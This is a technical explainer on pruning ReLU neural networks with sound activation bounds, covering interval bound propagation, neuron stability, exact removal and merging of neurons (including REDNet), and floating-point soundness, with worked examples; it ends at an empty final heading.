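# Pruning a neural network with activation bounds: finding the connections that can affect a given output

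## What it means for a connection to affect an output

Pruning a neural network means deleting some of its parts so that a smaller network can do the same job. Most pruning methods choose those parts by a rule of thumb and then measure how much accuracy the network has lost. Activation bounds allow a stricter method. If every input has a known minimum and maximum, one can compute a range for every value inside the network, and some of those ranges prove that a neuron or connection cannot change a chosen output. Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, used such proofs to remove neurons and whole layers without changing what the network computes. With these proofs, one can prune once for all inputs within the stated ranges and then study particular inputs on the smaller network, for instance to prove that small changes to a photograph do not change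 its label.

### Neurons, weights and scores

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. The first layer holds the inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the last holds the outputs. The hidden layers in between consist of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the results and its own constant, the bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies an activation function to the sum and passes the result on. Work on bounds usually uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise.

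A connection links one neuron to one neuron in the next layer. It has a single weight, and its contribution is that weight times the value of the sending neuron. Training sets the weights and biases. After that, they are fixed, and only the inputs vary.

An image classifier usually outputs a score for each class and assigns the image to the class with the highest score. "The output" can therefore mean one score or a margin, which is the chosen class's score minus another class's score. The choice affects which weights can be pruned, because a weight that leads into the "dog" score does not affect the "cat" score.

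Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small network with two inputs and three hidden neurons whose single output is the larger of the two inputs:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms together rebuild x₂, since a single ReLU would lose its negative values. Whether the connection from the third hidden neuron to the output matters depends on which inputs we consider. With both inputs at −1, the network returns −1, but without that connection it would return 0. If x₂ is never negative, the third neuron is always 0 and its connection contributes nothing.

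### The input domain

The input domain is the set of inputs for which a claim has to hold, usually defined by a minimum and a maximum for each input value. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 784 pixels, and *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) lets each pixel take any value from 0 to 1. This domain is global because it contains every greyscale image of that size, nearly all of which are noise. A local domain is a small box around one image, such as all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.02.

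A deletion that is exact over the global domain is exact in every smaller box inside it and for every image, including images not yet collected, while one that is exact only over a local box may fail for the next image, which then needs its own calculation. The advantage of small boxes is that many more neurons stop varying in them. In aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, could establish fixed behaviour for 4.2% of the neurons over the whole domain and for 70.2% on average in small slices of it.

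Serra and colleagues also tried an intermediate domain, in which the 784 pixel values had to add up to between 15 and 320, limits they took from the images in the collection. This restriction excludes blank and almost white images without favouring any digit, and it sped up the search for removable neurons in 69.6% of the runs that finished in time. It also weakens the guarantee, which no longer holds for any future image whose pixel sum is outside those limits.

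### Three ways of not mattering

Suppose that the domain is settled and someone deletes one connection by setting its weight to zero. In the strictest sense, the connection did not matter if the output is the same number as before for every input in the domain. Serra and colleagues define equivalence of two networks in this way, as equality of their outputs at every point of a stated domain. For a network with one input x between 0 and 1, and a score that includes the term 3 × ReLU(x − 1), the arithmetic is short:

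3 × ReLU(x − 1) = 3 × 0 = 0 for every x from 0 to 1

A neuron can be irrelevant in this strict sense even if its value is not always 0. Lahav and Katz show a small network in which one hidden neuron has the value 1 when the input is 1. Replacing that value with 0 changes the next two layers, but a later layer cancels the change, so the output is still 12. The replacement also leaves the output unchanged for every other input. The range of a neuron's own value can be enough to prove that it is irrelevant, but a neuron whose value varies may also be irrelevant, and finding that out requires examining everything between it and the output.

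A weaker requirement is that the output may change, though never by more than a stated tolerance. If the term in the score is 3 × ReLU(x − 0.9) instead, the neuron reaches 0.1 at x = 1, and

0 ≤ 3 × ReLU(x − 0.9) ≤ 3 × 0.1 = 0.3

Deleting the connection lowers the score by at most 0.3. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) calls two networks ε-equivalent if their outputs stay within ε of each other over an input set. The calculation doesn't show whether 0.3 is a large change, because that depends on the scale of the scores.

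The third possibility is to ask only that the winning class stay the same. In another of Lahav and Katz's examples, the input 0.5 produces the scores 1.3 and 0.3, and removing one hidden neuron turns them into 1.0 and 0.6. The margin shrinks but stays positive:

1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0 before, 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 after

The neuron is active only for inputs above 0.2, where the first class would win without it, so it only increases that class's lead. Removing it doesn't change the predicted class for any input in the domain. Teuber and colleagues call this Top-1 equivalence. Bollig points out that a much smaller network can safely replace a larger one if it picks the same class on every input of interest.

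A deletion that leaves the output exactly unchanged also keeps the scores within any tolerance and preserves the predicted class. Neither of those two requirements implies the other. In the example just given, both scores move by 0.3, so the deletion exceeds a tolerance of 0.1 even though it never changes the class. Conversely, if the scores are 1.00 and 0.95, a deletion that lowers the first to 0.90 and leaves the second alone is within the same tolerance but changes the class.

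Pruning cannot change the predicted class if the margin is large enough. At worst, the two scores move in opposite directions, each by the full tolerance, which shrinks the margin by twice the tolerance. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) contains a pruning theorem based on this bound. If the pruned network's margin stays above twice the tolerance throughout a small box around an image, the original network assigns the whole box to the same class. For a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires a margin above 0.2.

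The three requirements also behave differently when deletions accumulate. An exact deletion leaves the outputs unchanged, so a second deletion, checked on the smaller network, has no earlier error to add to. When a tolerance is allowed, errors can add up, so two successive deletions that each change a score by at most 0.1 may together change it by 0.2. Keeping the winning class is the least convenient requirement, because deletions that are safe separately may not be safe together, so the whole set has to be checked again. For example, if the margin is 0.3 and each of two connections supplies 0.2 of it, removing either one leaves a margin of 0.1, but removing both changes the winning class. This requirement also discards information that some later studies need, such as how strongly the network favoured its answer.

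### Sound bounds and rules of thumb

In practice, one does not know the true range of every neuron and has to estimate it. The estimate must be a sound bound, meaning that no input in the domain can violate it, although it may be wider than the true range.

In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) work through a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons. A quick calculation places one neuron's pre-activation between −0.16 and 0.9, and a slower one narrows this to between 0 and 0.9. Both ranges are sound, but only the second proves that the pre-activation never drops below zero. The ReLU therefore always passes its input through unchanged, and one can treat the neuron as a plain weighted sum. The wider range doesn't justify this simplification because it leaves open whether the neuron ever switches off.

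It cannot lead to a wrong exact deletion, for the following reason. To delete a neuron because it is always off, one needs a computed maximum of zero or less for its pre-activation, and with a sound bound

true maximum ≤ computed maximum ≤ 0

If a neuron's computed maximum is zero or less, its true maximum is too, so the neuron is off for every input in the domain and its outgoing connections contribute nothing. A sound bound may overestimate the maximum, putting it above zero and keeping connections that could have been deleted, possibly a great many of them. When deletions may change the output by up to a set tolerance, the bound may similarly overestimate the change a deletion causes, but it cannot underestimate it.

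Observation on data has the opposite bias. It can underestimate a neuron's maximum, because an image outside the sample may push the neuron higher. Serra and colleagues tested this kind of evidence by finding the neurons that never switched between on and off across the training images, then running the test images. In classifiers for MNIST, 1.16% of those neurons switched on the test images. The shares were 0.60% for CIFAR-10 and 1.19% for CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs. These errors are small, but the test images come from the same collection as the training images, so the results give no limit on what an unusual input might do. Average activation is even weaker evidence, since a neuron that is off for almost every image and strongly on for a few has a low average.

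The size of a weight is a poor guide to what a connection can do, because the contribution also depends on the value of the sending neuron. A weight of 0.01 on a neuron with the value 500 contributes 5, while a weight of 4 on a neuron that always outputs 0 contributes nothing. Serra and colleagues found the second case in trained networks. Some connections they proved irrelevant had such large weights that pruning by size would have reached them only after removing about 99% of all connections. When both methods removed the same share of connections, pruning by size kept on average 18% of those the exact method removed.

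Lahav and Katz grant that the rules of thumb have been highly successful in shrinking networks, usually with retraining afterwards. For someone who cares about average accuracy, that may be enough. But the rules give no guarantee for inputs outside the sample, and an analysis that is meant to hold for the original network needs one. Serra and colleagues also note that even when ordinary pruning preserves overall accuracy, it can reduce accuracy much more for some classes than for others.

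### Why estimates are necessary

A ReLU neuron is stable over a domain if its pre-activation is never positive there (always off) or never negative there (always on). Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) state as a theorem in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* that deciding whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard. A construction from *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) turns a logical formula into a neuron that is off for inputs halfway between true and false, and that switches on for some input only if a choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. A fast exact test for stability would therefore also decide whether any given formula of this kind can be satisfied, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that.

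The question is also hard to answer for a whole network instead of one neuron. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding Top-1 equivalence of two ReLU networks is coNP-complete, as is deciding ε-equivalence. Having few inputs does not remove the difficulty either. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concerns an even simpler question, whether a network with three or more layers ever returns anything other than zero. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the time needed to answer it grows as the problem size raised to a power that must increase in proportion to the number of inputs.

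These are statements about the worst case. Serra and colleagues determined the exact state of every neuron in classifiers with two hidden layers of 800 neurons, but they warn that their method does not extend to very large networks. For those, one can compute activation ranges that are sound but may be too wide, and remove whatever can be proved removable from them.

Zhong and colleagues use such estimates before verification. They compute ranges, remove or merge the stable neurons, and pass the reduced network to a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for all inputs in a set. Many verifiers split a hard problem into many sub-problems, and they can solve each one on the smaller network. If the original domain contains many images, the same reduction is valid for all of them.

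## Computing the range of every neuron

Interval bound propagation gives sound bounds for a whole network with the least computation. It starts from the minimum and maximum of each input and moves forward one layer at a time. It computes each neuron's range from the ranges of the neurons that feed into it, treating those neurons as if they varied independently.

### The rule for one neuron

To find the smallest value that a neuron's pre-activation could take, one picks for each connection the end of the source's range that makes the contribution smallest. For a positive weight, that is the source's lower bound. For a negative weight it is the upper bound, because multiplying by a negative number turns the largest value into the smallest. The maximum uses the opposite ends. If a lies between 0 and 2 and b lies between 1 and 4, the pre-activation 3a − 2b + 1 has these limits:

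minimum = 3 × 0 − 2 × 4 + 1 = −7

maximum = 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 + 1 = 5

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the same rule in terms of the centre of each range, (minimum + maximum)/2, and its radius, (maximum − minimum)/2. For a layer with weight matrix W and biases b,

new centre = W · centre + b

new radius = |W| · radius

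W has one row for each neuron in the layer and one column for each source, and |W| is the same matrix with every minus sign removed. Multiplying a range by a weight w multiplies its centre by w and its radius by |w|, because a minus sign flips the range without changing its width. Adding the bias shifts the centre but doesn't change the radius. In the example, a has centre 1 and radius 1, while b has centre 2.5 and radius 1.5. The new centre is 3 × 1 − 2 × 2.5 + 1 = −1 and the new radius is 3 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 6, so the range is again −7 to 5.

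The next step is to apply the activation function to the pre-activation range. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of the range gives the smallest and largest outputs. A range of −7 to 5 becomes 0 to 5. The same method works for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, two older S-shaped activation functions. It fails for a function that goes down and then up, such as squaring. Squaring the ends of the range −1 to 2 gives 1 and 4, but the smallest output is 0 because the range contains 0.

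### Proof that the ranges are sound

Take any input in the domain. Let zⱼ be the value of neuron j in some layer for that input, and suppose that every such value lies in its computed range, so that lⱼ ≤ zⱼ ≤ uⱼ. For a connection with weight wⱼ into the next layer,

wⱼlⱼ ≤ wⱼzⱼ ≤ wⱼuⱼ if wⱼ is positive or zero

wⱼuⱼ ≤ wⱼzⱼ ≤ wⱼlⱼ if wⱼ is negative

Adding up these inequalities over all incoming connections, and adding the bias to each part, gives

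L ≤ pre-activation ≤ U

where L and U are exactly the minimum and maximum that the rule computes. An activation function σ that never decreases keeps the order:

σ(L) ≤ σ(pre-activation) ≤ σ(U)

The inputs lie in their ranges by the definition of the domain. If the values in one layer lie in their computed ranges, so do the values in the next, and therefore the ranges hold for every layer up to the outputs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) makes the more general point that chaining sound steps produces a sound result.

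The proof does not show that any input reaches L or U. In the first hidden layer, some input always reaches each bound, because the input values are independent and each can sit at whichever end of its range the rule uses. In later layers, the sources all depend on the same input values, so the rule may combine extremes that occur on different inputs. The bounds are then still sound but may be wider than the true range.

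Narrowing the input ranges never widens the resulting ranges. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) calls this property inclusion isotonicity.

### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. The first hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 2)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

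h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The second hidden layer has three:

g₁ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − 1.5)

g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃)

g₃ = ReLU(h₄ + 0.5)

There are two outputs, which have no activation function:

y₁ = g₂ + 2g₁

y₂ = g₃

The network has 17 connections with non-zero weights. Eight lead from the inputs to the first hidden layer, six from there to the second, and three to the outputs.

Both weights of h₁ are positive, so its minimum pre-activation is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and its maximum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. For h₂, the weight on x₂ is negative, so the minimum is 0 − 1 − 2 = −3, at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and the maximum is 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The same inputs give h₃ a minimum of −1 and a maximum of 1. The weights of h₄ have the opposite signs to those of h₃, and its range is the same.

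The centre-and-radius form computes the ranges for the whole layer at once. Both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The new centres are 2, −2, 0 and 0, and every new radius is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which gives the same four ranges.

After ReLU, h₁ lies between 1 and 3, h₂ is always 0, and h₃ and h₄ lie between 0 and 1. These are the source ranges for the second layer:

g₁: from 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 to 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5

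g₂: from 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 to 3 + 0 + 1 = 4

g₃: from 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

ReLU changes only the first of these ranges, which becomes [0, 0.5]. The first output then lies between 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 and 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 5, and the second output has the same range as g₃.

A neuron is stably active if its pre-activation range contains no negative values, and stably inactive if the range contains no positive values. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) calls all other neurons unstable.

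| Neuron or output | Pre-activation range | Range after ReLU | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | stably active |
| h₂ | −3 to −1 | 0 | stably inactive |
| h₃ | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | unstable |
| h₄ | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | unstable |
| g₁ | −1.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | unstable |
| g₂ | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | stably active |
| g₃ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | stably active |
| y₁ | 1 to 5 | no ReLU | output |
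| y₂ | 0.5 to 1.5 | no ReLU | output |

"Unstable" describes a neuron's computed range, and the neuron may never actually switch. The neurons h₃ and h₄ do switch. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, h₃ is on and h₄ is off, and swapping the inputs reverses this. But g₁ is never on, because h₃ and h₄ cannot both be positive. Interval bound propagation still labels g₁ unstable because it treats h₃ and h₄ as independent.

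Running the network on one input helps check the arithmetic, since any value outside its range in the table would reveal a mistake. With x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.8, the network gives h₁ = 2.1, h₄ = 0.5, g₂ = 2.1 and g₃ = 1, with the other hidden neurons at 0, so y₁ = 2.1 and y₂ = 1. All of these values lie inside the table's ranges.

To find the range of the margin y₁ − y₂, Gowal and colleagues recommend combining the final weights into a single weighted sum for the margin, then computing the range of that sum. Here this gives −0.5 to 4.5, the same as subtracting the two output ranges, because the two outputs share no neuron in the last hidden layer. When they do share one, combining the weights first can give a much narrower range. For example, if two scores are 2a and a, with a between 0 and 1, the margin is a, which lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting their separate ranges, 0 to 2 and 0 to 1,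 gives −1 to 2.

### The cost

Gowal and colleagues say that interval bound propagation takes about as much computation as two forward passes (ordinary runs of the network). Each layer requires one matrix multiplication for the centres and another for the radii. Computing the minimum and maximum directly would take four multiplications per layer, because each depends on both the positive and the negative weights. The activation function is applied to the minimum and maximum, so in practice one converts back and forth between the two forms, which adds little computation.

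A digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 800 neurons and ten outputs has 1,275,200 weights. Computing the range of every neuron uses each weight twice, so it takes about 2.6 million multiplications, however many images the domain contains. Running the network on every corner of the 784-pixel box would take 2⁷⁸⁴ runs and could still miss the largest value of a neuron in a deeper layer, which may occur away from the corners.

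### Convolutions, pooling and skip connections

Image networks often contain convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. Each result is a weighted sum, so the rule above still applies. Applying the ordinary convolution to the old centres gives the new centres, and applying it to the old radii, using the absolute values of the weights and no bias, gives the new radii.

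Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each patch with one number. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal positive weights, so it averages the lower bounds and averages the upper bounds. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the patch. Raising any value can't lower that maximum, so the new lower bound is the largest of the lower bounds and the new upper bound is the largest of the upper bounds. For a patch whose four values have the ranges 0 to 1, 0.2 to 0.6, −1 to 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.4,

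average pooling: −0.125 to 0.525

max pooling: 0.3 to 1

The third value can never be the maximum, since it stays at or below 0.1 while the fourth is at least 0.3.

A skip connection adds the values of an earlier layer to those of a later one. The lower bound of each sum is the sum of the two lower bounds, and the upper bound is the sum of the two upper bounds. Skip connections make the network a graph rather than a simple stack of layers, so one has to compute each node's range after the ranges of all the nodes that feed it, as Albarghouthi does. The resulting range is sound but often wider than necessary, because adding the bounds ignores that both values depend on the same inputs.

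Some networks also multiply two varying values. Since the signs may differ, Albarghouthi multiplies each end of one range by each end of the other and keeps the smallest and largest of the four products. If one value ranges from −1 to 1 and the other from −3 to −2, the products are 3, 2, −3 and −2, so the result ranges from −3 to 3.

### Rounding errors

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. The true value of an upper bound computed as 0 might be slightly above 0, which would be enough to make a supposedly exact deletion wrong. The standard remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up after each operation, which widens the ranges slightly but keeps them sound. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents an early verifier, DeepZ, as sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic, the limited-precision arithmetic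 that computers normally use. Many tools are not sound in this sense.

Rounding the bounds outward accounts for rounding errors in the analysis, but the network's own arithmetic also rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that outward-rounded ranges contain the exact real-number value but can miss the output of a deployed network, which may add the same terms in a different order or at a different precision. In their example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴.

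Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much this matters for robustness certificates, which are proofs that no input within a given distance of an image changes its class. The certificates came from a limit on how fast the scores can change, not from intervals, but they also assumed exact arithmetic. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search at the usual distances found no test image with a false certificate. Murray then altered the MNIST classifier by adding one million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output biases to cancel the effect. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certified test images now had false certificates.

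Rounding is therefore a small concern for ordinary networks, but it could be a serious one for a network from an untrusted source. A strict guarantee for the deployed network also needs a limit on its own rounding errors, and a neuron should count as stable only if its whole range is farther from zero than that limit. In the example network, h₂ has an upper bound of −1, so errors in the seventh decimal place can't switch it on.

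### From interval arithmetic to current verifiers

Interval arithmetic is much older than its use on modern networks. The American mathematician Ramon Moore published *Interval Analysis* in 1966, and engineers and scientists have long used the technique to track rounding and measurement errors. In 1994 Sebastian Thrun used intervals to extract if-then rules from trained neural networks, with experiments on a robot arm. He wanted to make the networks easier to understand.

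Researchers verifying modern networks took up the idea around 2018. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) certified robustness with abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on whole sets of values at once. Intervals are the simplest such sets. Wang and colleagues built ReluVal, to their knowledge the first system to use interval arithmetic for formal guarantees about the security of deep networks. They found plain intervals too loose for this purpose, so they added two refinements to narrow them.

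Other researchers trained networks to suit the bounds. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, computed bounds during training to steer it towards provably robust networks. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, extended this approach to ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100, two much larger image networks with skip connections. Gowal and colleagues showed that even plain interval bounds could work well in training. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, they lowered the verified error rate from 3.67% to 2.23%. This rate is the share of test images for which a verifier cannot prove that every permitted change leaves the classification correct. The result depends on training the network to have narrow interval bounds. Someone pruning an existing network lacks this advantage,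 and Gowal and colleagues concede that the bounds can be quite weak for networks in general.

Current tools therefore often use interval bound propagation as a first pass. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a program that first computes interval ranges for every neuron and sorts the neurons into stable and unstable. It then applies back-substitution, which expresses a bound in terms of earlier layers and takes more computation, only to the unstable neurons. It also skips back-substitution in the first hidden layer, where interval ranges are already exact. The program's guarantees hold only up to rounding, which LeCates and Wu say is also true of other leading tools. In the example network, g₁ would be the only hidden neuron that needs back-substitution.

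## Removing neurons whose state is fixed

Once the computed ranges prove that a neuron is stable, one can remove it without changing any output in the input domain. This means editing two weight matrices: W₁, which leads into the neuron's layer, and W₂, which leads out of it. If v holds the values of the layer before, the pre-activations of the next layer are

W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · v + b₁) + b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are the biases. Each neuron in the layer has a row in W₁ and a column in W₂. Kumar, Serra and Ramalingam (2019), in *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks*, gave an early version of the removal rules and proved that they preserve the outputs. In the same year, *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2019) proposed using a verifier to find parts of a network that never affect its output.

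### Neurons that are always off

A stably inactive neuron always returns 0, so it adds nothing to the next layer. Removing neuron i means deleting row i of W₁, entry i of b₁ and column i of W₂.

In the example network, h₂ has a pre-activation between −3 and −1. These are the weights between the two hidden layers:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
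| g₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| g₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Removing h₂ deletes its column here, together with its row (1, −1) and its bias of −2 in the first hidden layer. Three connections disappear: the two from the inputs to h₂, and the one from h₂ to g₂. The network now has 14 connections instead of 17, and

g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₃)

Both outputs are unchanged as long as x₁ and x₂ stay between 0 and 1. Outside that domain they may differ. For example, at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, h₂ is 2 in the original network, and g₂ is 11 there but 9 in the pruned network.

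In a fully connected network, deleting a neuron removes many more connections. In a classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 800 neurons, each neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 + 800 = 1,584 connections. Deletions in neighbouring layers compound, so removing 20% of the neurons from each hidden layer leaves 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the connections between the two layers.

If every neuron in a layer is off for every input in the domain, the earlier layers can't affect the output, so the network always returns the same result. Serra and colleagues compute that result by running the network on one arbitrary input, then delete all the hidden layers.

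### Neurons with a constant value

A neuron can also have a range of zero width without being off. If it always returns the constant c, its contribution to neuron j of the next layer is always the weight w between them times c. One therefore deletes the neuron as before and adds that contribution to the bias:

new bias of j = old bias of j + w × c

For example, suppose a neuron always returns 0.4 and feeds two others with weights 5 and −1. When we delete it, we add 2 to the first one's bias and subtract 0.4 from the second one's. A neuron that is always off returns 0, so deleting it leaves the biases unchanged. The rule also works for an input whose minimum and maximum are equal, such as a border pixel that is always black.

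Serra and colleagues apply this rule to neurons whose incoming weights are all zero, which always output ReLU(bias). Pruning can create such neurons. If all of a neuron's inputs are constant, folding them into its bias leaves it with no incoming connections, so it is also constant and can be folded in turn. With interval bound propagation, a pre-activation range has zero width only if every input with a non-zero weight is constant.

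### Neurons that are always on

For a stably active neuron, ReLU returns its input unchanged, so the neuron is just a weighted sum. A weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum. If every neuron in a layer is stably active, one can therefore remove the layer and connect its neighbours directly:

W₂ · (W₁ · v + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁) · v + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The new weight matrix is W₂W₁ and the new bias is W₂b₁ + b₂. If some neurons in the layer are always off, one deletes them first.

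Folding can also narrow the ranges. Take an input x between 0 and 1 and two active neurons with the values p = 2x + 1 and q = 3 − x, which feed a pre-activation p + 2q − 4. Since p lies between 1 and 3 and q between 2 and 3, interval arithmetic gives

minimum = 1 + 2 × 2 − 4 = 1, maximum = 3 + 2 × 3 − 4 = 5

After folding, the pre-activation is (2x + 1) + 2(3 − x) − 4 = 3 for every x. The x terms cancel because they are now in the same sum, so the neuron is constant.

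Whole layers are rarely stable, however. In their 2020 paper, Serra and colleagues did not expect to fold a layer of a trained network except over a very small domain. Usually some neurons in a layer are active and others unstable. One can still fold the active ones, but their inputs then have to bypass the layer. In the example network, h₁ is always x₁ + x₂ + 1, so without h₁

g₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1 + h₃)

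Now x₁ and x₂ feed g₂ directly, skipping the first hidden layer. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) contains a similar case with four inputs between −1 and 1 and four hidden neurons. Interval bounds put the fourth pre-activation, u₂ + 2, between 1 and 3, and leave the other three neurons unstable. Replacing the fourth neuron with its weighted sum turns the output into

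x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ + u₂ + 2

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the remaining hidden neurons and u₂ is an input that now goes straight to the output.

Skip connections cause no problems in a formula, but many tools require each layer to feed only the next. They can also outnumber the connections they replace. Folding k active neurons in the first hidden layer of the 784–800–800 classifier removes 1,584 × k connections and can add up to 784 × 800 = 627,200. If it adds that many, the total falls only when k is at least 396. If the next layer had just 10 neurons and the previous one 800, folding 10 active neurons would be enough, because it would remove 8,100 connections and add at most 8,000.

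### Merging active neurons within a layer

To avoid skip connections, one can keep some of the active neurons and express the others in terms of them. Serra and colleagues do this when the incoming weights of one active neuron are a combination of those of others in the same layer. Take two active neurons:

a = x₁ + x₂ + 1

b = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 5 = 2a + 3

If a later neuron uses 4a + 0.5b, this equals 5a + 1.5. One can delete b, change the weight on a from 4 to 5 and add 1.5 to the later neuron's bias. In general, if the weights of neuron i are the sum of αₖ times the weights of the neurons k that remain, then

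hᵢ = Σ αₖhₖ + (bᵢ − Σ αₖbₖ)

The pseudocode in the 2020 paper by Serra and colleagues mistakenly has a plus sign in place of the minus sign, but the proof in the same paper has the correct sign.

The number of active neurons left after merging is the rank of their weight rows, which is the number of linearly independent rows. Exact combinations may be scarce in trained networks, and two later methods relax the requirement. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges neurons whose outputs are nearly proportional on a sample of inputs, even if they are not always active, so the smaller network only approximates the original. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) uses a constant in place of neurons with similar outputs and includes the possible error in the next layer's bias. A property proved for that smaller network also holds for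 the original, but the added error may make some proofs fail.

### How REDNet merges active neurons

Zhong and colleagues found an exact method that does not depend on similar weights. Their program, REDNet, replaces k active neurons with n new ones, where n is the number of neurons in the next layer. Each neuron in the next layer receives only one weighted sum from the active neurons, however many there are, so REDNet creates one new neuron for each sum.

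In their illustration, two inputs between −1 and 1 feed five hidden neurons, of which one is always off, three are always on and one is unstable. If u is the value of the unstable neuron, substituting the weighted sums of the active neurons gives these outputs:

y₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 − u

y₂ = 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 + u

REDNet needs a new neuron for x₁ − x₂ + 1, but this sum can be as low as −1, and ReLU would turn negative values into 0. The program therefore raises the bias by 1 and subtracts 1 afterwards:

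y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2) − 1 − u

The sum inside the ReLU now ranges from 0 to 4, so the ReLU never changes it. The other sum, 3x₁ + x₂ + 7, is always at least 3, so it needs no correction. The network now has three hidden neurons instead of five, and it still has ordinary layers.

The proof of equivalence follows the same steps. Let A be the set of active neurons in a layer. Their combined contribution to the next layer is Mv + c, where M is the product of the columns of W₂ and the rows of W₁ that belong to A, and c is the product of the same columns and the biases of A. Choose a vector B large enough that Mv + B is never negative in the domain. Then

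Mv + c = ReLU(Mv + B) − B + c

M has one row for each neuron in the next layer, so the right-hand side needs exactly n new neurons. The unstable neurons are unchanged and the neurons that are always off contributed nothing, so every pre-activation in the next layer is the same as before. Any sound lower bound on Mv is enough to choose B, and a loose bound only makes B larger than necessary.

This is exact for real numbers, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their program uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors. A very large B could make these errors worse, as the huge biases did in Murray's altered classifier.

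Merging saves neurons only if k is larger than n. REDNet therefore starts at the last hidden layer, which feeds a small output layer, and works back towards the inputs. Suppose a classifier has 10 outputs and two hidden layers of 800 neurons, each with 600 active and 200 unstable. In the last hidden layer, the 600 active neurons become 10, leaving 210 neurons in total. The first hidden layer now feeds 210 neurons instead of 800, so its 600 active neurons become 210, leaving 410 in total. Starting with the first layer would save nothing there, because merging would replace its 600 active neurons with 800.

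Layers farther from the output benefit less. With the same proportions, the third hidden layer from the end would keep 200 + 410 = 610 neurons. The fourth would keep all 800, because its 600 active neurons would feed 610 neurons in the next layer.

In the example network, g₂ and g₃ feed two outputs, so merging them would still leave two neurons. h₁ is the only active neuron in the first hidden layer, and folding it would save just one connection and create two that skip a layer. It is simpler to leave the active neurons in place and continue with the 14 connections that remain after deleting h₂.

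REDNet also converts networks with skip connections into ordinary stacks of layers. Where a value has to bypass a ReLU, the program sends it through a new neuron with a bias large enough to keep the neuron active, then cancels that bias. It also converts convolutions into ordinary weighted sums. The method does not cover layers that multiply two varying values.

### What REDNet removed

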